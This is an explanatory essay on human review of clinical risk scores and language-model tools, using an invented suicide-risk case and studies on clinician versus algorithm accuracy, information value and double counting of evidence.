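# What clinicians know that medical algorithms and language models do not, and what human review adds

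## What clinical models are given and what clinicians know besides

Hospitals and clinics use software to estimate how likely a patient is to come to harm, to warn staff when the estimate is high and, more recently, to draft text such as replies to patients' messages. In most of these uses, a clinician looks at the model's output and accepts, changes or rejects it before it affects care. This step is called human review.

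There are two reasons for human review. Models make mistakes that somebody should catch, and clinicians know things about their patients that nobody gave the model. A better model could in principle catch the mistakes, but no model can use a fact it never received. *Context* here means facts about a particular patient that bear on the decision and that the model did not receive when it produced its output. *Re-checking* means examining whether the output is right given the information the model did receive. The question is how much context adds, and whether human review mainly supplies context or mainly re-checks the model's work.

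### Inputs, outputs and the reviewer's place

Ruth Adler, an invented 58-year-old patient, writes to her clinic: "Well, the new pills haven't killed me yet, more's the pity. Can I take them at night instead?" Software scans the message and flags it as a possible suicide risk. Her doctor, Dr Lund, also invented, opens the flag. He knows that Ruth's brother died last week, that he changed her antidepressant four days ago, and that she has joked about her own death at nearly every appointment for ten years. The death and the drug change make the message more worrying, while the joking makes it less so. Context can therefore be a reason to take an alarm more seriously as well as a reason to dismiss it.

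Real clinics use software much like this. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online. The system first filters out messages that contain none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness". A statistical formula then estimates the probability of crisis from the text of each remaining message. Every ten minutes the software posts the flagged messages, with links to the patients' charts, to a channel where crisis specialists read them and mark each flag appropriate or inappropriate. The formula uses only the text of the message, while the specialist can also read the chart. Dr Lund would have both, as well as ten years of knowing Ruth.

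A risk score is a number, computed from recorded patient data, that estimates the chance of an outcome. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, tested one at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. To estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days, the model uses the patient's age, sex, race, diagnoses, medications, number of hospital visits over the previous five years, and a measure of deprivation for their zip code.

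A clinic can turn such a score into an alert by setting a threshold. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial in neurology clinics that set the threshold at 2%. The software computed the score as the patient checked in, and if it was above the threshold, either opened a pop-up window or showed an icon in the record. The clinician then decided whether to ask the patient anything at all. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of the encounters with a pop-up and 4% of those with only the icon.

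Language models read and write free text, and people decide what text to give them. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied draft replies at a large Dutch academic hospital. The model received instructions, the patient's message and selected items from the chart, including age, allergies, the medication list and future appointments. The clinician saw the message and the draft, started from the draft or a blank page, and had to review the text before sending it.

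### Reading the accuracy figures

Studies of these systems report the same few measures, including sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a model scores two messages from people in crisis at 0.9 and 0.4, and three messages from people not in crisis at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the clinic flags every message scoring above 0.5, it catches one of the two crises, a sensitivity of 0.5. It correctly leaves two of the other three messages unflagged, a specificity of 0.67. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 catches both crises but reduces specificity to 0.33.

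AUC does not depend on the cut-off. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one crisis message and one non-crisis message, in which the crisis message has the higher score. Here that is true of five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

At Cerebral, the model reached a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.97 each among messages that had passed the word filter. About a third of its flags were still false, because even after filtering, ordinary messages outnumbered crises by more than 17 to 1. On an earlier, smaller set of messages, however, Swaminathan and colleagues measured a specificity of only 0.12, meaning that the model flagged almost nine in ten messages that were not crises. They attribute the difference mainly to sampling, since the earlier set included messages from the week before a crisis, which are hard to tell from crisis messages.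 But by their own counts, such messages made up less than a third of the non-crisis examples they labelled, so they can't explain the whole difference. The model was also retrained in between. A good part of the 0.97 specificity may come from messages that, unlike Ruth's, nobody would mistake for a crisis.

The Vanderbilt score had an AUC of 0.797 across the medical center but 0.544, barely above guessing, in behavioral health, where a psychiatric patient would be seen. Whether such scores should guide care at all is disputed. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) reports that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using them to predict repeat self-harm, but describes the evidence for that advice as very limited.

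Clinicians' predictions of suicide and self-harm are not very accurate. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites an AUC of 0.73 for clinicians' predictions of suicide attempts and 0.55 for deaths, and a pooled sensitivity of 0.31 for later self-harm. Knowing more about patients therefore does not by itself produce good forecasts, but a clinician who is less accurate than a model can still improve on its predictions by using facts that were not in the model's data.

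### Four ways for information to go missing

Some facts are never recorded. Ruth mentioned her brother's death on the phone while rescheduling an appointment, and Dr Lund did not write it down. No software that works from Ruth's record can take account of it.

Other facts enter the record too late for the model to use. Dr Lund changed Ruth's prescription during a visit, when a score computed at check-in, like Vanderbilt's, would already have been on his screen. Anything a patient says in the consulting room is likewise in the record by evening, but the output the clinician reviewed was produced without it.

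A fact can also be recorded on time and still not be passed to the model. If Dr Lund switched Ruth from citalopram to sertraline, her input to the Vanderbilt score would stay the same even if the software recomputed the score that night, because it groups drugs by class and both are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors. Clinical notes are the larger omission. Lee, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients*, searched the hospitals' earlier notes on people who had come to emergency departments with suicidal thoughts, looking for six hardships, including chronic stress, homelessness and loneliness. Adding these to the Vanderbilt score raised the AUC for a suicide attempt within 90 days from 0.645 to 0.734 at the urban hospitals, and from 0.547 to 0.680 at the rural ones. At the rural hospitals, the hardships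 alone did slightly better than the hardships and the score together.

Notes may not always help. *Structured data vs. unstructured data in machine learning prediction models* (2022), a meta-analysis of suicide prediction, found that models built on coded data were as accurate as models built on free text. Lee and colleagues' comparison tests the value of notes more directly, because it adds them to a fixed score for the same patients, but it covers only one score in one health system.

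Finally, a model can receive the information and misread it. *Multilingual Disparities in Large Language Model–Based Symptom Detection for Global Disease Surveillance* (2026) describes a post that contains the word "flu" although its writer plainly did not have flu. The model got this right in English and Arabic and wrong in German and French. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (2026), incomplete timestamps and conflicts between coded data and notes caused some of the tool's errors in reading charts. The tool failed to extract the right facts in 22 of the 300 charts, and the expert reviewers disagreed with one another about 28.

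Information that was never recorded, came too late or was not passed on is context by definition. Misread information may not be, so it needs separate discussion below.

### Which gaps would close

A model could be given much of what is on the list above, so the common claim that models structurally lack what clinicians know is too strong. Data links would supply most of what the record holds and the model does not get, for example by passing on the drug and the date as well as the class, recomputing after each visit, and including the notes. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* (2026) gives an example in which one line was enough. PathChat, a model that examines tissue images, gave proper weight to a transplant-related disorder over conventional lymphoma when the note "post-transplant patient" was attached. A pathologist using a tool that takes only images has to make that adjustment herself.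 But data links can pass on only what somebody has written down. Lee and colleagues entered a zero where they found no mention of a hardship, so hardships that nobody had recorded were counted as absent.

Ambient recording, in which software transcribes the visit and drafts the note, would catch things that people say aloud and nobody types. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify why facts were missing from notes drafted this way for 3,000 American primary-care visits, in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*. About 33% of the missing facts were only in the chart, and another 32% were examination findings and measurements that nobody had said aloud. The software also captures only what is said while it is recording, so it would have missed what Ruth said about her brother on the phone.

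The remaining option is to ask the clinician. Cohen and colleagues judged that a short question could recover nearly half of the missing facts. When they tested this with up to five questions to a simulated clinician who had the reference note, completeness rose only from 46.9 to 48.8 out of 100. Part of the reason must be that five answers of at most five words can't fill a note. Accuracy in diagnosis coding, where a single fact can determine a code, improved much more, from 31.4 to 44.3 out of 100. About 9% of the question-and-answer turns made the output worse, often because the question was redundant.

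Ruth's case looks more like coding than note-writing because one answer could change the decision. Patients leave facts like the bereavement out of a first message partly because they don't know what matters, as *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) observes of people seeking health advice from chatbots. Asking "Has anything happened this week?" might well bring it out, but it is less certain that a model would ask. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (2025) found shortcomings in information gathering in 37% of the general replies drafted to primary-care messages. In a pair of simulated conversations in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol complied when a caregiver asked it to stay focused, and never recovered some of the missing history. A designer could work on these failures of current practice.

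Some of what clinicians know would still not reach a model. A patient may tell one trusted person something she would never type or allow in her file. A clinician may notice a flat voice or a slow answer and not put it into words, and *A systematic review of the limitations of large language models* (2026) reports that language models have limited ability to recognize subtle signs of crisis. *Suicide Models and Treatment Models Are Separate Entities* adds that no model can foresee the personal conflicts that set off suicidal behavior. Clinicians cannot foresee them either, so this limit is not an argument for human review. The set of facts missing from a model's input is therefore narrower than the phrase "structurally lacks" suggests, and the clinician could supply some of them by taking ten seconds to write them down.

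### The joke, and the reviewer's other jobs

Misreading is the hard case because re-checking the words and supplying context look the same from outside. In both, the clinician presses the same button after the same few seconds. A stranger who read Ruth's message might notice that someone asking to take her tablets at night intends to go on taking them, and that "more's the pity" is a stock phrase. If the words are enough to correct the flag, the clinician is re-checking, which any careful reader or a better model could do. But if ten clinicians who have never met Ruth would split evenly over the message, and Dr Lund can settle the matter because of ten years of jokes with her, he is supplying context.

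A single error can involve both a faulty inference and missing information. *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models* (2026), a study of scoring patients' risk of blood clots, describes a model that inferred from notes about a dressing and a raised limb that a patient had spent more than three days in bed. The records did not say how active the patient was. A reviewer can see that the notes don't support the inference, but only someone who saw the patient, or asked, can say whether she was in bed that long.

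Knowing the patient does not guarantee the right answer either. Ruth's jokes date from when her brother was alive. A doctor who assumes she is joking as usual may dismiss a correct flag, so Dr Lund should probably ring her.

If he does, he has to judge what Ruth wants (perhaps a call from him and not from a crisis team) and answer for the decision. This is a separate job from supplying context or re-checking. Her wishes are partly context, since they are facts the software did not have, but responsibility isn't information, so a data link can't transfer it. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish systems that cannot act without a person from systems that a person only monitors and may interrupt. They also report the view that moral judgement and accountability should stay with people however capable machines become. That view is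 a reason to keep a reviewer even if clinicians add little information, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the reviewer knows more.

### What would count as evidence

If clinicians supply context, their judgement should predict patient outcomes after researchers account for everything the model received. Their advantage should shrink when researchers withhold the extra facts from them or give the model the same facts. If clinicians mainly re-check the model's output, they should do about as well with a stranger's chart as with their own patient's, and they should catch errors that are visible in the model's inputs. To test that, researchers need to show them outputs known to be wrong, because people sometimes give a machine's output too much weight and accept its errors, which is called automation bias.

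Records of actual reviews could answer the question more directly if they included reasons, but most do not. Swaminathan and colleagues did not re-examine the false flags at Cerebral, so we don't know whether the specialists rejected them because of the wording or because of something in the chart. In the neurology trial, clinicians left 40 comments across 596 encounters, and four of them called the alert inappropriate for the patient. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that in live pilots nearly all AI-drafted replies needed a clinician's edits before sending. Counting edits doesn't show whether a doctor was fixing a clumsy sentence or adding something they remembered about the patient.

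## How a less accurate judge can still add information

### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. He found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Later reviews had similar results. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, cites a review of 136 comparisons. The formula did better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the experts did clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the rest were close.

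Meehl meant to compare two ways of combining the same data. In several of the studies he used, though, the experts had more data than the formula, so the studies also give some evidence about the value of context. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's accounts of some of them. In one, by Sarbin, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 University of Minnesota students by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. The university's counselors had the same two numbers plus further test scores, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. In the two groups Sarbin reported, the clerk's predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.45 and 0.70, and the counselors' at 0.35 and 0.69. If the extra material helped the counselors, something else they did cancelled the benefit.

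A study by Melton comes closer to human review because its counselors knew the formula's prediction when they made their own. They had just interviewed the student for at least 45 minutes. Their predictions still tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the difference was of borderline significance. But counselors who predicted badly on their own did as well as the good ones once they could use the formula's table. The counselors were graduate students, and Meehl complained that researchers knew too little about how skilled the experts in such comparisons were.

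Recht retells another of Meehl's examples, in which an expert should predict better than a formula. Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, so a formula gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should lower the estimate almost to zero, but a formula with no input for broken legs can't. Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at noticing such things. He insisted only that someone track their accuracy. Once a clinician has made a definite guess, he wrote, "we can check up on him actuarially", meaning that we can count how often guesses like it turn out right.

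Recht argues that formulas are bound to win when predictions are scored by averages. If 100 patients have identical recorded data and ten of them will come to harm, anyone who has only those data can do no better than predict "no harm" for all 100 and be right 90 times. A formula fitted to past cases will make the same prediction, and a clinician who tries to treat each patient as unique using the same data can at best match it. This explains well why formulas win when both sides have the same data, but it doesn't cover cases like the broken leg, in which someone knows an extra fact about one patient. That person can separate the patient from the other 99 and may then score above 90.

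### What needless overrides cost

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl (1989) warned in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see exceptions that aren't there, so often that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

A few wrong corrections can cancel the gain from the right ones. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about 1,000 patients. For 20 of them, a fact outside the model's data makes its answer wrong. It answers correctly for 784 of the other 980 (80%). A clinician who catches all 20 exceptions adds 20 correct answers, but wrongly overriding 20 of the 784 correct answers would cancel that gain.

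She may also override the model for some of the 980 because she thinks she sees an exception. If the model is right about 80% of these patients too, ten needless overrides change eight correct answers to wrong ones and correct two wrong ones, for a net loss of six. After about 33 needless overrides, she has cancelled the gain from her 20 good ones, and the total number of correct answers is the same as if she had accepted all of the model's answers.

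To improve on the model's accuracy, she has to accept its answer in more than 96% of ordinary cases. If she catches only ten of the 20 exceptions, she can make no more than 17 needless overrides. Each needless override does more harm when the model is more accurate. If the model were right about 95% of ordinary cases, 22 needless overrides would cancel the benefit of catching all 20 exceptions.

This arithmetic assumes that her needless overrides fall on ordinary cases at random. If they fall mostly on cases where the model's reasoning looks shaky, and the model is right about only half of those, her overrides would correct about as many errors as they introduce. Her re-checking would then make up for her poor sense of what counts as an exception. The arithmetic also treats all errors as equally bad. Ringing a patient who turns out to be fine does much less harm than failing to ring one who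 is in danger, so a clinic might accept 100 needless calls for 20 necessary ones. It should be much less willing to let her wrongly dismiss alarms.

### Accuracy and information

Melton's counselors and the clinician with 53 overrides can look as if they know nothing useful, but their accuracy alone can't show that.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 20% risk of harm, and 20 of them are harmed. The model's most accurate yes/no prediction is "no" for everyone, which is right for 80 patients. A clinician predicts harm for 30 of the 100, and 12 of those 30 are harmed. She is right for those 12 and for 62 of the 70 patients she did not pick, or 74 in all, so she is less accurate than the model. Yet 40% of the patients she picked are harmed, compared with 11% of the rest, while the model gave both groups the same risk.

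Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, describe the same situation with a small mathematical model. Let Y be the outcome, for example how ill a patient becomes on a scale where zero is average. The outcome is the sum of three unrelated parts:

Y = X + U + noise

X is what the record shows, U is what only the clinician can see, and the noise is what nobody could have predicted. X is spread evenly between −2 and 2, U is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The algorithm has only X, so it predicts X, which is the best possible prediction from that information.

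The clinician sees both X and U but notices only whether each is good or bad news, counts it as +1 or −1, and adds the two. Her forecast also varies for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as tiredness, by as much as the noise in the outcome itself. Alur and colleagues measure accuracy by the average squared error, which counts large misses heavily. The algorithm's error is 1.33 and the clinician's is 2.67. Rescaling her forecasts as well as possible lowers her error only to 1.92.

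Her error of 2.67 has four sources. Unpredictable noise and her own inconsistency contribute 1.00 each. Reducing X to good or bad news adds 0.33, and doing the same to U adds another 0.33. Inconsistency is the largest source she could change, but without it her error would still be 1.67, which is higher than the algorithm's. Predicting the average outcome for every patient would also give an error of 2.67, so taken at face value her forecasts seem worthless.

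A second clinician in the same paper ignores U and forecasts from the sign of X, with her own inconsistency added. With these numbers, her average squared error is 2.67, the same as that of the first clinician, who uses U crudely. The first clinician's forecasts contain information that the algorithm lacks and the second's contain none, but comparing accuracy can't distinguish them. A model's greater accuracy is therefore weak evidence that doctors have nothing to add.

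More data or a better method would not give the algorithm the first clinician's information about U. Any algorithm that uses only X makes the same prediction for two patients with the same X, even if it has learned from every patient in the world. Her forecasts for those two patients will differ, and on average she will give the higher forecast to the patient with the higher U. Alur and colleagues turned this difference into a statistical test for records of past decisions. The claim that an algorithm cannot learn about U from X depends on the two being unrelated. If bereaved patients tend to miss appointments, for example, an algorithm can recover some of the information about bereavement from the missed appointments in their records.

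Comparing patients whom an algorithm cannot tell apart also helps researchers separate context from re-checking, if they choose the groups carefully. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, distinguish patients with identical inputs from patients who merely get the same score. If clinicians can reliably tell which of several patients with identical inputs will do badly, they must be using something outside those inputs. If the patients only share a score, clinicians may have extra facts, or they may be re-checking, which means making better use of data that the score combines badly.

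The 2024 paper also gives a minimum for how much the clinician's judgment can improve predictions within such a group. It uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the algorithms being considered can't separate the patients in a group, a simple rule based on the clinician's judgment will have a squared error lower than any of theirs by at least four times the square of the covariance between her judgment and the outcome. Of the 100 patients above, she picked 30, and 20 came to harm, including 12 of those she picked. The covariance is therefore 0.12 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, and the guaranteed improvement is about 0.014. The actual improvement is about 0.017, since predicting 20% for everyone gives a squared error of 0.160, while predicting 40% for the patients she picked and 11% for the others gives 0.143.

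### What the clinician's information is worth next to the model's

These improvements are examples of marginal value. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a piece of information as the most it could reduce the expected cost of error for someone who used it perfectly. The marginal value of the clinician's information is then the value of both parties' information together minus the value of the model's alone:

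v(clinician | model) = v(clinician and model) − v(model)

The paper writes this the other way round, for what a model adds to a person, but the definition works in both directions.

With the numbers for X and U, predicting the average for everyone gives a squared error of 2.67. Knowing X reduces it to 1.33, and knowing X and U reduces it to 1.00, which is the noise that nobody can predict. So the marginal value of U is 0.33. How much of that reaches the final prediction depends on what the clinician passes on:

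| What the algorithm receives besides X | Squared error | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.33 | 0 |
| The clinician's overall forecast | about 1.20 | about 0.13 |
| Whether U is good or bad news | 1.08 | 0.25 |
| U itself | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Her forecast conveys well under half of what she knows, because it mixes U with her inconsistency. In this example, at least, a clinic would gain more by asking her for the missing fact than for her forecast.

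The marginal value of information can be much smaller than its value on its own. If a radiologist and a model both look only at the same X-ray, each may be valuable alone but add almost nothing to the other. The marginal value can also be larger, as Amin and colleagues show with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The clinician and the model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and they rely on separate evidence. If only one of them has looked and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%, because so many people are healthy that most flags are false. If both have looked and both raise a flag, the chance is 83.1%. A hospital that treats only when disease is more likely than not would never treat on one party's evidence alone, so each party's information has considerable value only when combined with the other's.

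An average can hide how much a fact matters to a particular patient. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) therefore measures the value of information both over all cases and in a single case. Catching all 20 exceptions in the override example raises accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.4%, but each of those 20 patients gets a right answer instead of a wrong one. The paper also found that people improved more over working alone when their model had more of the information they lacked.

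### Counting the same fact twice

All of these values assume that somebody uses the information perfectly. Suppose a score gives Ruth Adler a 4% risk of a suicide attempt. Dr Lund knows that her brother has died, and the score has no input for that. Suppose also that a recent bereavement is six times as common among patients who go on to attempt suicide as among those who don't. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. (All the figures here are invented.)

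To use a likelihood ratio, Dr Lund has to turn the risk into odds. A risk of 4% means odds of 4 to 96. Multiplying by six gives 24 to 96, which is a risk of 20%. If the score's inputs were unrelated to the death, 20% would be the right answer.

But suppose Ruth had already visited the clinic several times and been diagnosed with insomnia because of her brother's illness and death, and that the score uses both the visits and the diagnosis. Together they raised her odds fourfold, from 1 to 96 (a risk of about 1%) to 4 to 96 (4%). The 4% therefore already includes most of the effect of the bereavement, even though bereavement is not itself an input. If the bereavement as a whole should multiply her odds by six, the part still missing should multiply them by only 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. That gives 6 to 96, or about 6%.

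Dr Lund arrives at 20% by double counting. He treats his own evidence and the score as independent when both rest partly on the same facts. If his clinic calls out a crisis team at 10%, he will call one out for a patient whose risk is 6%. He is right that the brother has died, that the death matters and that nobody told the software. But knowing about it makes his decision worse, because otherwise he would leave the estimate at 4%, which is closer to the true risk than 20% is.

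Reassuring facts can mislead Dr Lund in the same way. Suppose that ten years of jokes about death, with no attempt, would on their own justify a factor of one sixth. The score already accounts for the absence of earlier attempts, so he should apply a factor of only two thirds, which lowers the estimate from 4% to 2.7%. If he applies the full one sixth, he counts that absence twice and gets 0.7%. At a threshold of 2%, like the one in the neurology trial, he would then wrongly decide not to ask Ruth anything.

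To adjust the score for a patient's bereavement, the clinician needs to know how much bereavement changes the risk among patients with the same score. He can't easily find this out. A score of 4% doesn't show which inputs produced it, and even a list of inputs wouldn't show how much of the bereavement's effect they already account for.

Amin and colleagues work out what this mistake, which economists have measured among radiologists, does to decisions over many patients. In their model both parties collect clues, all equally informative, and the clinician treats the AI's output as if it shared none of hers. Say she has ten clues and the AI has 16, and eight of these are the same. Two clues are hers alone. Let general knowledge about patients be worth another ten clues, and set the squared error of someone who has only that knowledge at 1.00. Their formulas then give:

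- 0.50 for the clinician alone
- 0.40 for the clinician who sees the AI's output and double counts
- 0.38 for the AI alone
- 0.36 for someone who counts each of the 18 different clues once

Combining the clinician's prediction with the AI's gives a much more accurate result than hers alone, but a slightly less accurate one than the AI's alone, even though she knows two relevant things that it doesn't. The combination double-counts the eight clues they share, which reduces accuracy more than her two new clues improve it.

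How serious this gets depends on the share of the AI's clues that the clinician already has, which the paper calls the overlap. If the overlap is below one half, she always does better with the AI's output than alone. If it is above one half, a weak AI leaves her worse off than working alone. For instance, if the AI has only four clues and she already knows three of them, seeing its output raises her error from 0.50 to 0.52.

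Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it will inevitably do better alone than with a clinician who double counts, however much their evidence overlaps. This follows only if clinicians never learn to allow for shared evidence. In the same model, a clinician who combines the evidence correctly always improves on the AI, as long as she has information it lacks. The result is therefore better read as a reason to help reviewers see which of their facts are new than as a reason to remove reviewers. It may also overstate how well clinicians do, because the model assumes that apart from double counting they weigh everything perfectly, with none of the inconsistency that was so damaging in the X and U example.

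### What theory leaves open

The theory doesn't specify how often real exceptions occur. If there were two per 1,000 patients instead of 20, about three needless overrides would cancel the benefit of catching both, while with 100 exceptions it would take 167 needless overrides to cancel the benefit of catching them all. How often exceptions occur also depends on the model's data. Recht points out that computers can now process far more of what clinicians write down than Meehl could have expected, and a broken leg stops being an exception once the model's data include the note that mentions it.

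The theory also doesn't show how well clinicians recognize exceptions. Professor Glotz's leg is an easy case, because a plaster cast is obvious and everyone knows it makes an evening out less likely. Clinicians mostly deal with facts like Ruth's bereavement, which usually isn't followed by a suicide attempt and may or may not change what they should do. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, but in 1989 nobody had tested the idea properly. Meehl had also wanted to know whether some clinicians are consistently better than a formula, and Pollock quotes his complaint that only five of his studies had evaluated the clinicians separately. Answering either question requires a record of what clinicians decided about patients the model didn't distinguish between, and of what happened to those patients afterwards.

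## Tests on past decisions

To test whether clinicians' judgments add anything to a risk score, researchers have gone through hospital records. They have also asked clinicians for forecasts and then tracked what happened to the patients.

### Swapping doctors' decisions

In 2023, Alur and colleagues applied their test for extra information to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The patients had come to the emergency departments of three hospitals in one American health system, where doctors had to decide whether to admit them or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple tool to help with this decision, adds up points for two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools and fainting, for a total between 0 and 23. It scores one of the blood tests differently for men and women. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1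 can safely go home.

The researchers counted patients as having needed admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met this definition. The table compares the doctors' decisions with what would have happened if the hospitals had admitted everyone above a certain score.

| Rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
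|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Most of these rules are more accurate than the doctors, but much of the gap comes from the doctors' caution. They sent home only about 1% of the patients who needed admission, but to do so they admitted three-quarters of those who didn't. The most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission, which no hospital would accept. The one rule as cautious as the doctors, which admits everyone who scores above 0, was slightly less accurate than they were.

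To find out whether the doctors knew anything beyond the score's nine inputs, Alur and colleagues paired patients who had identical values for all nine. Suppose a doctor admitted the first patient in a pair, who then needed a procedure, and sent home the second, who recovered. Swapping the two decisions would create two errors, because it would send home the patient who needed the procedure and admit the one who didn't. If the doctors had got both patients wrong, swapping would remove both errors. If both patients had the same decision or the same outcome, swapping would not change the number of errors.

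Doctors who knew nothing beyond the nine inputs could not tell which patient in a pair was in more danger, so swaps should add errors about as often as they remove them. To see how far chance alone could upset that balance, the researchers made 1,000 copies of the data, gave every pair in each copy a 50% chance of being swapped, and counted the errors.

They tested 1,000 identical pairs. Swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It would have made no difference in the other 956, in many cases because the doctors had admitted both patients. None of the 1,000 shuffled copies had as few errors as the real decisions. A fair coin tossed 44 times has less than a one in ten billion chance of landing heads at least 42 times.

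The doctors' caution can't explain this result. Every swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one needless admission and one wrongful discharge together, so the result holds no matter how much worse a hospital considers one error than the other.

But the effect is small. In the 44 pairs that mattered, the doctors made four errors, while tossing a coin would have led to 44 on average. That is 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients, or two percentage points of accuracy. The doctors may have known more, but the test can't detect what they knew about a pair when they admitted both patients.

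### What the doctors may have known

Alur and colleagues suggest blood thinners as an example. These drugs make bleeding worse, and the score has no input for them, but an emergency doctor can ask whether the patient takes them. The patient's record may not mention them, especially if she has seldom seen a doctor. For many patients it will, and a model with access to the medication list could then take them into account. The paper concludes that no algorithm trained on the nine inputs could capture everything the doctors used, but this does not rule out an algorithm trained on more information.

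The score uses its nine inputs in a less detailed form than the record does. It sorts each blood test into a few bands and reduces the pulse to whether it is above or below a cut-off, and the researchers matched patients on these simplified values. Two "identical" patients could therefore have different pulses, and the doctor would have seen the actual numbers. In some of the 42 pairs, the doctor's extra information may have been only the reading on the monitor. In others, it may have been how ill the patient looked, which perhaps nobody wrote down. The test detects extra information but doesn't identify it, so it can't show how much of it a better data link would supply.

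In 2024, Alur and colleagues compared the doctors, on the same patients, with a broader set of algorithms: small decision trees that use up to three yes/no questions about the inputs. They sorted the patients into seven groups within which no such tree should be able to predict differences in outcome. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions were still related to what happened to the patients. But when they added the decisions to the predictions for 724 patients they had set aside, the average squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

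The doctors' judgment seemed most useful in one of the seven groups. A hospital that asked doctors only about that group, and used the algorithm for the other 86% of cases, would have admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed it, compared with 99.7% when doctors decided every case. It would also have admitted 53.6% of those who didn't need it, compared with 77.0%. The guidelines require hospitals to admit at least 99% of patients who need it, and the researchers warn that this approach may not be suitable for real use. Most of its advantage comes from being less cautious than the doctors rather than from using what they knew.

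A more serious difficulty is that admitting a patient can produce the outcome that makes the admission look right. Two patients might have the same kind of ulcer, which would stop bleeding without treatment. One is admitted, and a specialist finds the ulcer and closes it, so she counts as having needed admission. The other goes home and heals, so he counts as not having needed it. Swapping the two decisions would therefore count as two errors, even if the emergency doctor had chosen at random which patient to admit.

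Patients who bled again after going home could also have gone to a hospital outside the health system. The data would count them as correctly discharged, which again favors the doctors.

Alur and colleagues argue that the first problem is limited because a specialist decides who has a procedure. Emergency doctors therefore can't confirm their own guesses, but the specialist still sees only the patients those doctors admitted. Even if this problem accounted for half of the 42 pairs, the remaining 21 against two would be very unlikely to arise by chance (about one in 30,000). So the doctors probably did know something extra, though the two percentage points may overstate how much it helped. On the other hand, the definition of needing admission leaves out blood transfusions, which the score was partly designed to predict, so a doctor who admitted a patient only for a transfusion would count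 as wrong.

### Reading the same X-ray

An expert can also improve on an algorithm without knowing any extra facts. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms from a public competition. Each assessed the same 500 chest X-rays for signs of atelectasis, the collapse of part or all of a lung, using only the images. The majority opinion of five other radiologists served as the right answer.

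Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. For 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms classified the lung as collapsed, while the radiologists sometimes disagreed. The paper reports that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these patients, but this result depends on its measure of performance, a correlation that is zero for anyone who gives the same answer every time. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so each algorithm was right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times.

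The radiologists' answers contained information that the algorithms' yes/no answers lacked. When the first radiologist said no, the lung had not collapsed in 18 of 35 cases (51%), compared with 28% of the whole group. This information cannot have come from context, because the radiologists received nothing that the algorithms had not. They were re-checking the same images, and another algorithm might learn to detect what they saw. Other radiologists supplied the answers counted as correct, so part of the advantage may also come from a shared way of describing borderline images.

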